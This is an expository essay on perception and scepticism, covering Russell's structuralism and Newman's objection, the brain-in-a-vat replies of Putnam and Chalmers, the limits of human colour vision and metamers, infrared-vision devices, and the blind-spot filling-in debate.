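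Kant's readers still disagree about what he meant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* explains. On the two-worlds reading, the lemon we see and the thing in itself are two different objects. On the two-aspects reading, there is only one lemon. In some versions of this reading, it has a side we can know and a side we cannot, while in others we can consider it either as we perceive it or apart from how we perceive it. The two-worlds reading resembles the theory of sense-data, but a direct realist could accept the two-aspects reading.

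Kant also wrote that things in themselves affect us and so give rise to our sensations. This has long troubled readers, because he seems to apply the concept of cause to things it is not supposed to apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant's Transcendental Idealism* traces the difficulty back to the book's first critics.

### Russell's inference from percepts to causes

The difficulty disappears if we may reason from percepts to their outside causes, as scientists do. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell assumed that we may, and asked how much such reasoning could establish. His main principle was that different percepts have different causes. If you hear two notes at once, for example, two physically different stimuli have reached your ear.

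Suppose that three tuning forks vibrate 200, 300 and 400 times a second, and that you hear a low, a middle and a high note. You can pair each note with a fork so that one note sounds higher than another exactly when its fork vibrates faster. Russell would say that the notes and the vibrations have the same structure. In general, a relation R among some things has the same structure as a relation S among others if there is a one-to-one pairing f such that

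x R y if and only if f(x) S f(y).

Two things can have the same structure even if their corresponding parts are not alike. A gramophone record has the same structure as the music it produces, although its grooves do not resemble sounds. Russell concluded that we can infer only the structure of the outside world from our percepts. On this view, a physicist may use the difference between blue and red, but not "the blueness of blue".

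Russell was agnostic about everything beyond structure. Physics describes the mathematical pattern of a light wave, but he thought that, for all we know, the wave itself could consist of events rather like small parts of a visual percept. He did not think anyone had shown this, and he rejected the philosophical arguments that everything must be mental.

Russell also saw that the inference works in only one direction, because different causes can produce the same perception. Two glasses of water can look identical even if only one contains typhoid bacteria. He thought this made all inference to the physical world somewhat precarious.

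A more serious weakness is that Russell's principle doesn't guarantee that the order of our perceptions matches the order of their causes. Suppose an ear hears the 300 fork as lowest, the 400 fork as next and the 200 fork as highest. Different notes still have different causes. The causes even form a series "in some respect", as Russell said they must, but that respect may only be how high they sound to this ear. If any respect will do, we can always find one, so we learn almost nothing from the claim that the causes form a series.

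### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman turned this weakness into a general objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He considers four people of whom A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while A and C are strangers, as are B and D. If you draw a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance, you get a ring.

Russell defined a relation so broadly that any list of pairs counts as one. We can therefore arrange a lemon, a spoon, the Moon and Lisbon in a ring by listing the pairs lemon and spoon, spoon and Moon, Moon and Lisbon, and Lisbon and lemon. We can make such a list for any four things and any pattern, so saying that *some* relation arranges four things in a ring tells us only that there are four of them.

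How much you learn from a claim about structure depends on whether the relation is named. Four people form six pairs, each of which may or may not be acquainted, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance, and only three of these are rings. If all 64 were equally likely, learning that acquaintance forms a ring would give you log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits. Learning only that some relation forms a ring would give you no information, because that is true of any four people.

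Russell said that we know the structure of the outside world but not the relation that produces that structure. Newman replied that, in that case, we know nothing about the outside world except that it exists and, perhaps, how many things it contains.

Newman argued that even if a bare list of pairs isn't a real relation, real relations with the required pattern are just as easy to find. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" joins a to each of the others and joins no other pair. This relation is trivial, but it is more than a list. A defender of the structural view then has to say that the relation must be an important one, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of relations about which we know nothing else. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested "causal proximity",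 which holds between events that adjoin or overlap in space and time.

Readers have usually taken Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 as an admission that we know more than pure structure. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the letter is missing a crucial "not", which would change our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge. Whatever Russell thought, Newman's objection defeats the claim as he published it.

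Demopoulos and Friedman revived the objection in 1985, and it is now a problem for structural realists, who hold that science reveals the structure of the unobservable world. Many of them restate a theory by replacing each theoretical word with "some property". For example, "charge moves this needle" becomes "some property moves this needle". The restated theory still describes the needle in ordinary terms, so it can be false. But according to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), it amounts to little more than the claim that the original theory fits everything we can observe. A structural theory of perception has the same problem, because it can describe our percepts fully and still give us almost no information about their causes.

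### Causal and natural relations

Most replies to Newman limit which relations count. One proposal admits only natural relations, such as being heavier than something, and excludes arbitrary lists. Another requires the relations to be causal. If four dominoes stand so that each would knock over the next and the last would knock over the first, a causal relation arranges them in a ring, but no causal relation does this for the lemon, the spoon, the Moon and Lisbon. The claim that a *causal* relation has a certain pattern can therefore be false, so we learn something if it is true.

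Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi preferred to leave the relations unrestricted and add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only with the restriction they wanted to avoid. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, denies that Newman showed structural claims to be uninformative. This denial is hard to accept for the four objects, since knowing only that there were four of them was enough to know that some relation arranged them in a ring.

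A common complaint, which Smithson (2017) discusses in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, is that the restrictions abandon the spirit of the view. The complaint has some merit, because someone who knows that the pattern is causal must already understand what a cause is, which is more than mathematical knowledge. Newman had noticed this problem too. We would have to learn about causal proximity from our own percepts and then apply the idea to atoms. If we can know one such thing directly, it is unclear why we could not know others.

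On the restricted view, we can still know which events produce which others, as Helmholtz thought we could when he wrote about ripening berries. The view leaves open what those events are like apart from their effects. Some philosophers of physics would go further and say that structure is all there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* calls this the "ontic" view and distinguishes it from the "epistemic" view that structure is all we can know.

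### The brain in a vat

If we know only the causal pattern behind our percepts, very different worlds might share that pattern. Philosophers usually discuss a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat. A computer simulates a whole world and sends the brain the signals that it would receive from a body there. When the brain "moves" its hand, the computer updates the simulation and changes the signals to match. No observation could tell the brain where it is. Applied to someone holding a lemon, the sceptical argument in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* runs:

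1. If you know that you are holding a lemon, then you know that you are not a brain in a vat.
2. You do not know that you are not a brain in a vat.
3. So you do not know that you are holding a lemon.

Almost any belief about the outside world could replace the one about the lemon. Hilary Putnam attacked the second premise, and David Chalmers attacks the first.

### Putnam's reply from meaning

Putnam, in *Brains in a vat*, begins with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so most people would deny that it has drawn him. Resemblance alone does not make a line a picture of someone. Putnam thinks that words also need something more to refer to a thing: their users must have had the right kind of causal contact with such things, directly or through other people.

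A brain that has always been in a vat has had no such contact with vats. Its word "vat" refers at most to something in the simulation, perhaps to the part of the program that produces the experience of seeing a vat. Its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false, because it is not a brain in one of the simulated vats. If you are not in a vat, the same thought is false for you. So whoever thinks it is mistaken, and you can know that you are not a brain in a vat.

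Putnam's brain-in-a-vat argument covers only a special case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* points out. Putnam imagines a world that came about by chance and contains only brains, a vat and a laboratory of supercomputers. The brains have always been in the vat, and there are no programmers who might have passed on to them a word for real vats.

Many critics have objected that if Putnam were right, we could not know what our own words mean. You might know that "I am a brain in a vat" is false without knowing whether your "vat" refers to a tank or a piece of software. Ludwig (1992) answers in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that a causal theory of reference does allow people to know what they mean.

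Chalmers objects more simply that the sceptic can choose other words. What "water" refers to depends on what fills the speaker's lakes, and what "brain" and "vat" refer to may depend on the speaker's surroundings in the same way. But "computer" and "simulation" apply to anything that does a certain job, whatever it is made of. A brain in a vat can therefore correctly think that its experiences come from a computer simulation, and Putnam's argument does not rule out that yours do too.

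The argument also fails for anyone who has not been in the vat for long. Suppose scientists put a woman's brain in a vat last night. She had spent forty years among real vats, or at least among people who talked about them, so her word "vat" still refers to them. If she thinks "I am a brain in a vat" this morning, she is right. If she thinks there is a tree outside her window, she means a real tree, so she is wrong.

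### Chalmers's reply from structure

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) accepts that we cannot rule out a lifelong simulation, but denies that it would make most of our beliefs false. He treats the simulation hypothesis as a theory of what the world is made of. If physicists discovered that electrons consist of bits in some deeper computation, they would not conclude that there are no electrons, let alone no tables. There would still be tables even if someone outside our space and time had started the computation. He argues that a person who has always lived in a simulation is in the same situation, so her lemons are real and are made of bits.

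Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, supports this with an argument close to Russell's:

1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure, including causes and links to experience.
2. A complete simulation of a world has all the structure that makes ordinary claims about that world true.
3. So if those claims are true in the ordinary world, they are also true for someone who has always lived in the simulation.

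"Mass", for instance, means whatever property makes things hard to accelerate, subjects them to gravity and normally makes them feel heavy. In the simulation, some property of the computer's data has all these effects on the simulated lemon and the person who lifts it, so the lemon has mass.

The argument must answer Newman's objection. If structure meant only that some relation has the right pattern, a large enough heap of sand would make our beliefs about lemons true, and we could hardly ever be wrong. Chalmers therefore counts only causal and reasonably natural relations. A simulation meets this requirement because its data interact in the same pattern as the things they stand for. These interactions go through a processor, but they still count, just as we would still think things had mass if we discovered that gravity worked through some hidden mechanism.

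On Chalmers's view, our word "mass" refers to the property that plays the mass role in our world. If we have been in a simulation all along, that property is computational. Data can then have mass, and the Empire State Building has 331 million kilograms of it, by his figure. He agrees that if we built a perfect simulation of the building, which might run on circuits weighing a few grams, nothing in it would have such a mass, because our word would still refer to the property that plays the role in our world.

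The hardest objection concerns space. When you see a lemon in front of you, you seem to grasp what being in front of you is, not just that something plays that role. If so, your belief that the lemon is in front of you is false in a simulation that contains no such arrangement, whatever the simulation's structure. The philosopher Terence Horgan, whom Chalmers answers in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, likewise thinks that a brain in a vat is systematically wrong about its world. Chalmers replies that physics may already have ruled out space as it seems to us. Relativity makes lengths depend on the observer's motion, and in some theories space isn't fundamental at all, yet we still accept that some people are six feet tall.

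This is a good reply to someone who trusts physics, and it fits Russell's view that physical space shares only mathematical properties with the space we see. A naive realist has less reason to accept it, because if the lemon's shape and position are part of the experience, we know more about them than the role they play. The dispute about simulation therefore depends partly on the older dispute about what seeing is.

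Other critics question how much of our knowledge the reply saves. Helton (2023) argues that it cannot secure our knowledge of other minds, and that without this we lose much of what else we think we know. For example, a simulated shopkeeper could sell you a lemon without having any experiences. Chalmers admits that a simulation need not reproduce other people's experiences, but answers that a lemon could exist even if everyone else lacked a mind. Hanley (2016) argues that the view does not defeat scepticism, basing his argument on the meaning of words for natural kinds, such as "water". Chalmers also concedes that our beliefs about the world would be false if our experiences had no cause and were orderly by coincidence. He dismisses this case because almost any other explanation of the order would be better.

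### The person moved yesterday

Chalmers reaches a different conclusion about someone who entered the simulation only recently. Suppose that yesterday someone in Tucson was connected to a computer without noticing, and then seemed to fly to Las Vegas and walk into a casino. The person's idea of Las Vegas comes from a life in the outside world, so it is about the city in Nevada, and the belief "I am in Las Vegas" is false. Older beliefs, such as that there is water in the oceans, are still true. If the computer had instead created the person yesterday, complete with memories, their beliefs about the present would be true and their beliefs about the past false.

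The woman who went to bed last night and woke up in a vat is therefore wrong about everything she now sees, on Chalmers's account as well as Putnam's. But Chalmers also suggests that if someone's experiences have had several kinds of cause, the dominant one may determine which beliefs are true. If she stays in the vat for sixty years, her beliefs about the trees around her should become true at some point, even if nothing in her experience or in the computer changes at that moment. This isn't absurd, since the meanings of words do drift in this way, but it makes the truth of her beliefs depend on a date she can't discover.

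Russell's principle holds for her even on the first morning. If a lemon and a lime look different to her, something in the computer must differ, and with patience she could work out a good deal about how the program behaves. Her mistake is to think that this structure belongs to the fruit in her own kitchen.

Chalmers acknowledges that his argument does not address doubts that threaten only a few of our beliefs at a time, and that such doubts may be enough for the sceptic. Neither reply helps against the suggestion that you were moved last night. You can only say, as with Hohwy's deceiver, that the move was very improbable to begin with.

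## Does missing most wavelengths mean missing reality?

Much of the light in a room is invisible to people. A hot kettle gives off infrared light as it cools, and a person standing next to it may feel some of this as warmth but can't see it. People sometimes conclude from such cases that the senses hide reality, which could mean either that our view of the world is partial or that it is false. Someone who can't see infrared has a partial view of the kettle, but that view is false only if the kettle also appears to have a feature it lacks.

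### The visible range

People can see light with wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The limits aren't sharp, because sensitivity falls off gradually at both ends. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* (Weener, Khachatryan and Baziyan, 2026) puts them at about 380 and 740 nm.

Writers often call this a tiny share of the spectrum, but the share depends on the scale. Suppose the spectrum runs from gamma rays with a wavelength of a trillionth of a metre to radio waves a kilometre long. The range from 400 to 700 nm then makes up these shares:

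| Scale | Visible share |
|---|---|
| Wavelength | 0.00000003 percent |
| Frequency | 0.0001 percent |
| Octaves (doublings of wavelength) | 1.6 percent |
| Energy of sunlight | about 40 percent |

If we included radio waves 100 kilometres long, the visible share of the spectrum, measured by wavelength, would fall a hundredfold, though people would see as much as before. The visible share of sunlight doesn't depend on where we end the spectrum. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than half of the Sun's energy is infrared and most of the rest is visible. The share of sunlight is the most relevant measure for an animal that finds food by daylight, since sunlight contains very little gamma or radio radiation for the food to reflect.

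Opsins, the pigments in the photoreceptors, set the limit at the red end because only a photon with enough energy can make them change shape. A photon's energy in electronvolts (eV) is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so a violet photon of 400 nm has 3.1 eV, a red photon of 700 nm has 1.8 eV, and an infrared photon of 1,000 nm has 1.2 eV. Fu and colleagues put the energy needed to trigger the change reliably at about 1.6 eV, which corresponds to 775 nm.

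A pigment that changed shape more easily would have a disadvantage. Heat also makes opsins change shape occasionally, and the photoreceptor then sends the same signal as if it had caught a photon. In the simplest model, the rate of these false signals is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy needed and kT is a measure of heat energy, about 0.027 eV at body temperature. If E falls by 0.1 eV, the rate rises by a factor of

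e^(0.1/0.027) ≈ 40.

Real pigments are more complicated, but those that respond to longer wavelengths tend to produce more false signals, as the physiologist Horace Barlow suggested in 1957. An eye that responded to infrared would therefore be less reliable in dim light. In this case, a narrow range helps make perception accurate.

The limit at the violet end has a different cause. Weener and colleagues explain that some human cones can respond to near-ultraviolet light, but the lens absorbs it before it reaches them. People who have had a lens removed can see some ultraviolet, as the painter Claude Monet reportedly did after a cataract operation. Reindeer have no special pigment for ultraviolet either, but their corneas and lenses let through about 15 times as much short-wavelength light as ours. This helps them find lichen, which absorbs ultraviolet, on snow that reflects it. By absorbing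 ultraviolet, the human lens helps protect the retina, which long exposure damages.

### Univariance and metamers

People also miss differences between lights they can see. A cone is more likely to absorb photons of some wavelengths than others, but every absorbed photon has the same effect, whatever its wavelength, so the cone's signal depends only on how many photons it absorbs. The physiologist William Rushton called this the principle of univariance.

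The three types of cone, L, M and S, are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Suppose that L and M cones absorb these numbers of photons from three lights (the numbers are invented, and S cones absorb almost none from any of the three):

| Light | L cones absorb | M cones absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yellow photons | 9 | 6 |
| 50 green photons | 4 | 5 |
| 100 red photons | 5 | 1 |

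An M cone responds equally to 100 red photons and to 10 green ones, so a person who had only M cones could not distinguish a bright red light from a dim green one. A person who also has L cones can, because L cones absorb more of the red light. But 50 green photons and 100 red ones together produce the same L and M signals as 100 yellow photons, so the mixture and the pure yellow look identical, although they have no wavelength in common. Vision scientists call such lights metamers.

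Every colour screen relies on metamers. A lemon in a photograph on a phone looks yellow because the screen's red and green dots excite the cones much as light from the peel does. Fong, Doyle and colleagues trace the method back to at least 1861, when James Clerk Maxwell projected red, green and blue images on top of one another at the Royal Institution in London (*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, 2025).

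We can count how much the cones merge. If we measure a light's intensity every 10 nm from 400 to 700, we get a list s of 31 numbers. Each cone type multiplies these numbers by its own sensitivities and adds up the results. If A is the table of sensitivities, with 3 rows and 31 columns, the cone signals are

c = A s.

Two lights s and t look the same, in the same surroundings, if

A(s − t) = 0.

This condition consists of three equations, one for each type of cone, so the lights can differ in 31 − 3 = 28 independent ways and still look the same.

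The number 28 depends on how finely we measure, just as the visible share of the spectrum depends on the scale. Measuring at every nanometre would give 301 numbers and 298 invisible dimensions. In practice we miss less than we would expect from either number. Most natural surfaces reflect light in a smooth curve across the spectrum, and a handful of numbers describes such a curve well, so natural things hardly vary in most of these dimensions.

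People can also detect some metamers without an instrument. A wax lemon may match a real one under a shop lamp but not in daylight, because daylight has a different spectrum and the two surfaces reflect it differently.

Metamers are better evidence than infrared that vision can mislead, because they affect things we do see. But whether they make perception false depends on what we take a colour to be. If looking yellow meant looking like light with a wavelength of 580 nm, every yellow on a screen would be an illusion. If it means looking like something that excites the cones in a certain ratio, a lemon and its photograph on a screen are both as they look. Neither seems to have any particular spectrum. A viewer is mistaken only if they conclude that two lights are physically the same because they look the same, like someone who concludes that two towns are the same size because a map marks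 both with a dot.

### What other animals detect

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the surroundings that an animal can detect and act on. His best-known example is a tick that waits on a twig. When it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, it lets go. If it lands on something warm, it finds a patch without hair and bites. Uexküll thought almost nothing else in the forest affects the tick. He also reported that it will suck up any liquid at the right temperature. An animal with so few signals is easy to fool, but in a forest a warm thing that smells of butyric acid is nearly always a mammal.

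Some animals can sense light that opsins cannot detect. A mouse's body gives off most of its infrared light at around 10,000 nm, where each photon carries about 0.12 eV, less than a tenth of what an opsin needs. Weener and colleagues describe how pit vipers detect this radiation with heat-sensitive channels in a pit organ on the head. Many photons together warm the organ slightly, so no single photon has to trigger a response. The snake gets a rough thermal image of its prey, though a mouse and a stone with the same shape and temperature would produce much the same image.

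Mantis shrimps have up to 16 types of photoreceptor, some of which respond to ultraviolet light or to polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Weener and colleagues report that mantis shrimps scan a scene and recognize colours quickly but imprecisely, without finely comparing the receptors' signals, so the extra receptor types don't let them distinguish far more colours than we do.

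Some women have four types of cone, because the genes for the L and M pigments lie on the X chromosome and come in several versions. Most of these women don't see an extra dimension of colour, probably because the brain doesn't use the fourth signal separately. The number of receptor types therefore sets an upper limit on how much an animal can distinguish, and later processing of the signals determines how much it does distinguish.

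### Adding infrared, and adding a colour

A new sense might bring information, meaning the ability to distinguish situations that used to seem the same. It might also bring a new quality of experience, such as a colour nobody has seen before. Recent experiments that altered the limits of human vision let us separate the two.

*Near-infrared spatiotemporal color vision in humans enabled by upconversion contact lenses* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes soft contact lenses containing nanoparticles. Each nanoparticle absorbs two or more infrared photons for every visible photon it emits. Two 980 nm photons, for example, together carry 2.5 eV, enough to produce a green 540 nm photon, which carries 2.3 eV. Scientific American's *New Contacts Let You See Infrared Light* reports that wearers could read Morse code from a flashing infrared lamp and sense where the flashes came from. They did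 even better with their eyes closed, because near-infrared light passes through the eyelids more easily than visible light.

The lenses produce blurred images and respond only to strong sources. Glen Jeffery, a neuroscientist at University College London, told the magazine that infrared goggles would be simpler for every use he could think of. But the lenses still give their wearers information, and Ma and colleagues also made a version that turns different infrared wavelengths into different visible colours, so wearers can tell them apart. The wearers don't experience a new quality, because the infrared lamp appears in ordinary colours. With open eyes, they might even mistake it for a green lamp, which they could not have done without the lenses.

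Fu and colleagues built a different device, glasses with a thin, partly transparent panel. Tiny particles of mercury telluride in the panel turn infrared light into electric charges, which drive a light-emitting layer. The charges first produce red light. When there are more than the red-emitting part can hold, the rest produce cyan light too. Stronger infrared light therefore changes the panel's colour as well as its brightness.

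This makes small differences easier to see. Fu and colleagues calculated that the infrared intensity must rise by 23.71 milliwatts per square centimetre for a viewer to notice it when only the brightness changes, but by 0.11, about 200 times less, when the colour changes too. They based the calculation on standard thresholds for noticing differences and did not test it on viewers. They showed that the panel could form an image of letters behind a silicon wafer, which blocks visible light but not infrared at 1,550 nm. They also recorded electrical responses from people's retinas to infrared light, and found none when they removed the device.

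The device can make different kinds of infrared light look the same. According to Fu and colleagues, the colour and brightness depend on the total number of charges, which rises if the infrared light is stronger or its wavelength is shorter. A faint light of 980 nm and a stronger one of 1,550 nm could therefore look alike, just as red and green lights can produce the same response in a single cone. The colours they measured at three wavelengths don't follow quite the same path, so the panel transmits some information about wavelength, but a viewer who doesn't know the intensity can't simply read the wavelength from the colour. Like the contact lenses, the panel adds information and shows it in familiar colours.

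Fong and colleagues wanted to know what people would see if light reached only their M cones. Any ordinary light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both, because the sensitivity of M cones overlaps completely with that of the other two types.

Fong and colleagues first classified 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type in a small patch of a person's retina. An infrared camera then tracked the eye's tiny movements while a laser delivered 100,000 pulses a second, each aimed at a particular cone. The person saw a coloured square, nearly twice as wide as the full moon, slightly to one side of where they were looking. The researchers named its colour "olo".

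Five people made 222 colour matches in the experiments. The critical ones compared olo with light of a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce. The closest wavelengths were between 501 and 512 nm, but even these looked paler than olo, and people had to add white to olo before the two matched. When the researchers aimed the pulses two cones away from the target, the square took on the ordinary colour of the laser. Fong and colleagues estimate that even in the main experiment, two-thirds of the light the cones absorbed went into neighbours of the targeted cones, so nobody has yet seen what a pure M signal looks like.

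Olo is a new quality of experience, but a modest one, because it extends the range of colours without adding a new dimension to them. People described it as teal or blue-green and rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the pure lights that matched it in hue.

Seeing olo also adds no information about the surroundings. In another test, people could say which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, even though all the light came from one green laser. There was no red line in their surroundings, and a computer made them see one by choosing which cones to stimulate.

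None of the experiments clearly added both information and a new quality. A working fourth type of cone might add both, if the brain learned to use it. Weener and colleagues describe trials of gene therapy for achromatopsia, a condition in which the cones do not work and people see no colours. The sharpness and contrast of some treated adults' vision improved modestly. Treated children showed signs that their brains had begun to respond to signals from the cones, which suggests that a young brain may adapt better to a new kind of signal.

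### What the bandwidth figures measure

Even within the visible range, people act on only a small part of what reaches the eye. Zheng and Meister put the rate of information at about a billion bits per second at the senses and about 10 in behaviour, but the two figures measure different things.

The billion is a capacity, the most that the receptors could transmit if their input were ideal. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with random noise of about 1 millivolt, and it can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula from information theory then gives a capacity of

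20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second.

A cone comes near this only in bright, rapidly changing light, and someone looking at a blank wall receives far less. Estimates for later stages also vary widely. *The restless brain* puts the eye's output at a million bits per second, a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the optic nerve.

The figure of 10 bits per second measures how many possible actions a person chooses among. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explains that the typist's 10 bits amount to a choice among about 1,000 strings of letters each second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't affect the figure, because the text would be the same.

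To check that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, Zheng and Meister consider people who memorize a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds before starting to solve it, which gives 65/5.5, or about 12 bits per second. Some of their other figures are higher, including 30 to 50 bits per second for recognizing objects, but all are tiny compared with a billion bits per second.

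Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

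Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly points out that one decision to turn a face of the cube sets off many precise finger adjustments, guided by touch and sight. The figure includes the decision but not the adjustments. Jiang adds that nobody knows whether people have a faster stream of thoughts that never shows in behaviour.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a kind of learning. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a world where the orientations of lines spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this took only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The calculation shows that a brain can learn a general fact about its surroundings from very little information. It doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point, because a person who trips needs new information at every moment.

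The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore best read as a rate for deliberate choices, and it doesn't show that people perceive only that much. A low rate also wouldn't make perception false. The unused signals still matter because people can't know in advance which ones they will need. A driver looking from the road to the mirror to the speedometer needs different facts from each.

### How the four views interpret unseen light

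Infrared is the easiest case for direct realists, who hold, with Gibson, that perceiving only part of the world doesn't distort that part. Metamers, which are surfaces that look the same colour despite having different spectra, are harder for naive realists, who think that the lemon's yellow is part of what we experience. Since surfaces with quite different spectra can look the same yellow, this yellow can't be one particular way of reflecting light. It could be a large group of such ways, but only human cones explain why they belong together. A bird with four types of cone would group the same surfaces differently. Naive realists can answer that both groupings are real and that each animal sees the one its eyes are suited to. This is reasonable, but it makes colour depend more on the perceiver than common sense suggests.

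Olo is a further difficulty for them. Brewer says the white chalk looks red because it resembles red chalk. But no object has ever looked olo in ordinary light, so there is nothing for the laser's square to resemble. Brewer could say that it resembles very saturated teal things but looks even more saturated, but he would then have to explain "even more saturated" without an example.

For those who think that perception is inference, metamers are different causes that produce the same signal. Each cause makes the signal equally likely, so only prior knowledge or another observation, such as a look in different light, can favour one over the other. Usually the perceiver doesn't need to tell them apart, because it only needs to know something like whether a lemon is ripe.

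The narrow range of wavelengths we see doesn't support Hoffman's claim that percepts fail to resemble the world, although he can point out that different species have different interfaces, as his theory leads us to expect. The argument from unseen wavelengths also relies on a premise he can't use, that physics describes the light we don't see. We know that infrared light exists because physicists have measured it, and Hoffman regards physical measurements as part of the interface.

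The facts fit the structure view best. Russell held that different percepts have different causes, but that the same percept can also have different causes. Metamers are a clear example of the second point. Olo is consistent with the first. One laser produced several colours, but its light reached different cones each time, so the causes differed. The example shows only that different percepts need not reveal where their causes differ.

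### Do instruments remove the limit?

A spectrometer that measures light at 31 wavelengths can distinguish any two metamers that differ at those wavelengths. A thermal camera can show a mouse in the dark. In this sense, instruments remove the limit on which quantities people can know about, because a suitable device can turn anything that affects it into a signal people can see or hear.

Instruments don't remove the limit on how much a person can take in at once. A spectrometer might record 31 numbers for every point of a scene, but a colour screen can show only three of them at a time, so a viewer would need 11 pictures to see them all. Software could combine the numbers into one picture, but then some different spectra would look the same again. Instruments also miss some differences. For example, a spectrometer that combines all the light in each 10 nm step can't distinguish lights that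 differ only within a step.

People may disagree about whether using an instrument counts as perceiving. By Genone's definition, a person with a thermal camera perceives the mouse indirectly, by seeing a picture on a screen. The contact lenses are harder to classify, because the wearer doesn't look at a picture on them, but the visible light does come from the lens. Before making the lenses, members of the same team had injected nanoparticles into the retinas of mice, where the particles sat beside the photoreceptors and worked much more like an extra pigment than like a camera.

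Practice may matter as much as where the device sits. Users of Bach-y-Rita's camera came to perceive objects in front of them from vibrations on the skin. Weener and colleagues mention Neil Harbisson, an artist with achromatopsia who has an antenna implanted in his skull that turns colours into sounds. He can distinguish a lemon from a lime by colour, but this doesn't show that he experiences yellow as other people do.

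Some things affect our instruments only indirectly. Astronomers can't see dark matter with any telescope, but they infer that it exists from the way its gravity moves stars and bends light. An instrument only has to respond to some effect of a thing to detect it, even if the instrument works unlike any of our senses and the thing gives off no light. If something had no effect on anything we could measure, no instrument would reveal it.

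## What the brain does where the eye sends nothing

People can't see infrared light, and they don't seem to see anything in its place. But they do seem to see something in each eye's blind spot, where light arrives but the eye sends no signal. If you look at a striped wall with one eye, the stripes appear to continue through the blind spot. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the brain constructs the missing stripes or merely fails to register that they are missing.

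### The blind spot

The optic nerve leaves the eye at a spot on the retina that has no photoreceptors. Weil and Rees (2011), in *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, put this blind spot about 15 degrees from the fovea, the centre of the retina. It is about 5 degrees across, ten times the width of the full moon, and lies on the side of the retina nearer the nose. Because the lens inverts the image, the gap in the view is on the outer side, to the right of where the right eye is looking and to the left of where the left eye is looking.

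You can find your own blind spot by drawing a small cross on a sheet of paper and a dot about a centimetre wide, 8 cm to the right of the cross. If you close your left eye, look at the cross with your right eye, and slowly bring the paper towards you from arm's length, the dot vanishes at just under 30 cm and you see plain paper where it was. On lined paper, the lines seem to run straight through. The blind spot is big enough to hide a lemon a metre away, 28 cm to the right of the point you are looking at and slightly below it.

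With both eyes open, the two gaps fall in different places, so each eye sees what the other misses. This doesn't explain why people also see no gap when one eye is closed.

### Does the brain fill the gap or ignore it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the brain doesn't need to fill in what the eye leaves out. He imagined walking into a room whose wallpaper repeats one portrait of Marilyn Monroe hundreds of times. You see at once that all the portraits are Marilyns, although your eyes can make out only a few of them sharply. Dennett thought it absurd that the brain would copy the sharp portraits across an internal picture of the wall, since it only has to conclude that the others are the same. In his view, the brain likewise treats the blind spot as more of whatever surrounds it. He argued that we notice no gap because no part of the brain is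 set up to use signals from there, and lacking information about a place is different from registering that it is empty.

Much of this dispute is about format. A computer can store a yellow rectangle by recording "yellow" for every point inside it, or by recording the outline and the word "yellow" once. Dennett thought the brain does something like the second. He also suspected that people believe the brain does the first because they imagine an inner viewer who needs a finished picture to look at.

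The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher Patricia Churchland replied in 1993 in *Filling In: Why Dennett Is Wrong*. In one of Ramachandran's demonstrations, a person looks with one eye at a group of yellow rings, with the hole of one ring inside the blind spot. That ring looks like a solid disc, and it stands out from the others immediately, as a real disc would. This suggests that an early stage of vision fills in the yellow, rather than a later judgment about what is probably there.

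Ramachandran and Gregory had already found something similar away from the blind spot. When people stare at the centre of a screen of twinkling dots, a plain patch off to one side fades after a few seconds, and the twinkling seems to cover it. Weil and Rees note that such patches can leave after-effects, which are hard to explain if the brain has only stopped registering the patch.

Physiologists have since looked for activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. It is laid out like a map, with neighbouring points in the view sending signals to neighbouring neurons. In the studies that Weil and Rees review, neurons in the part of the map that corresponds to the blind spot responded when a bar crossed it. They responded more strongly when the bar was visible on both sides of the blind spot than when it was visible on only one, so they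 were not just picking up stray signals from one edge. They also responded about 12 milliseconds later than they did to the same stimulus through the other eye, which may mean that signals travel to the next visual area and back.

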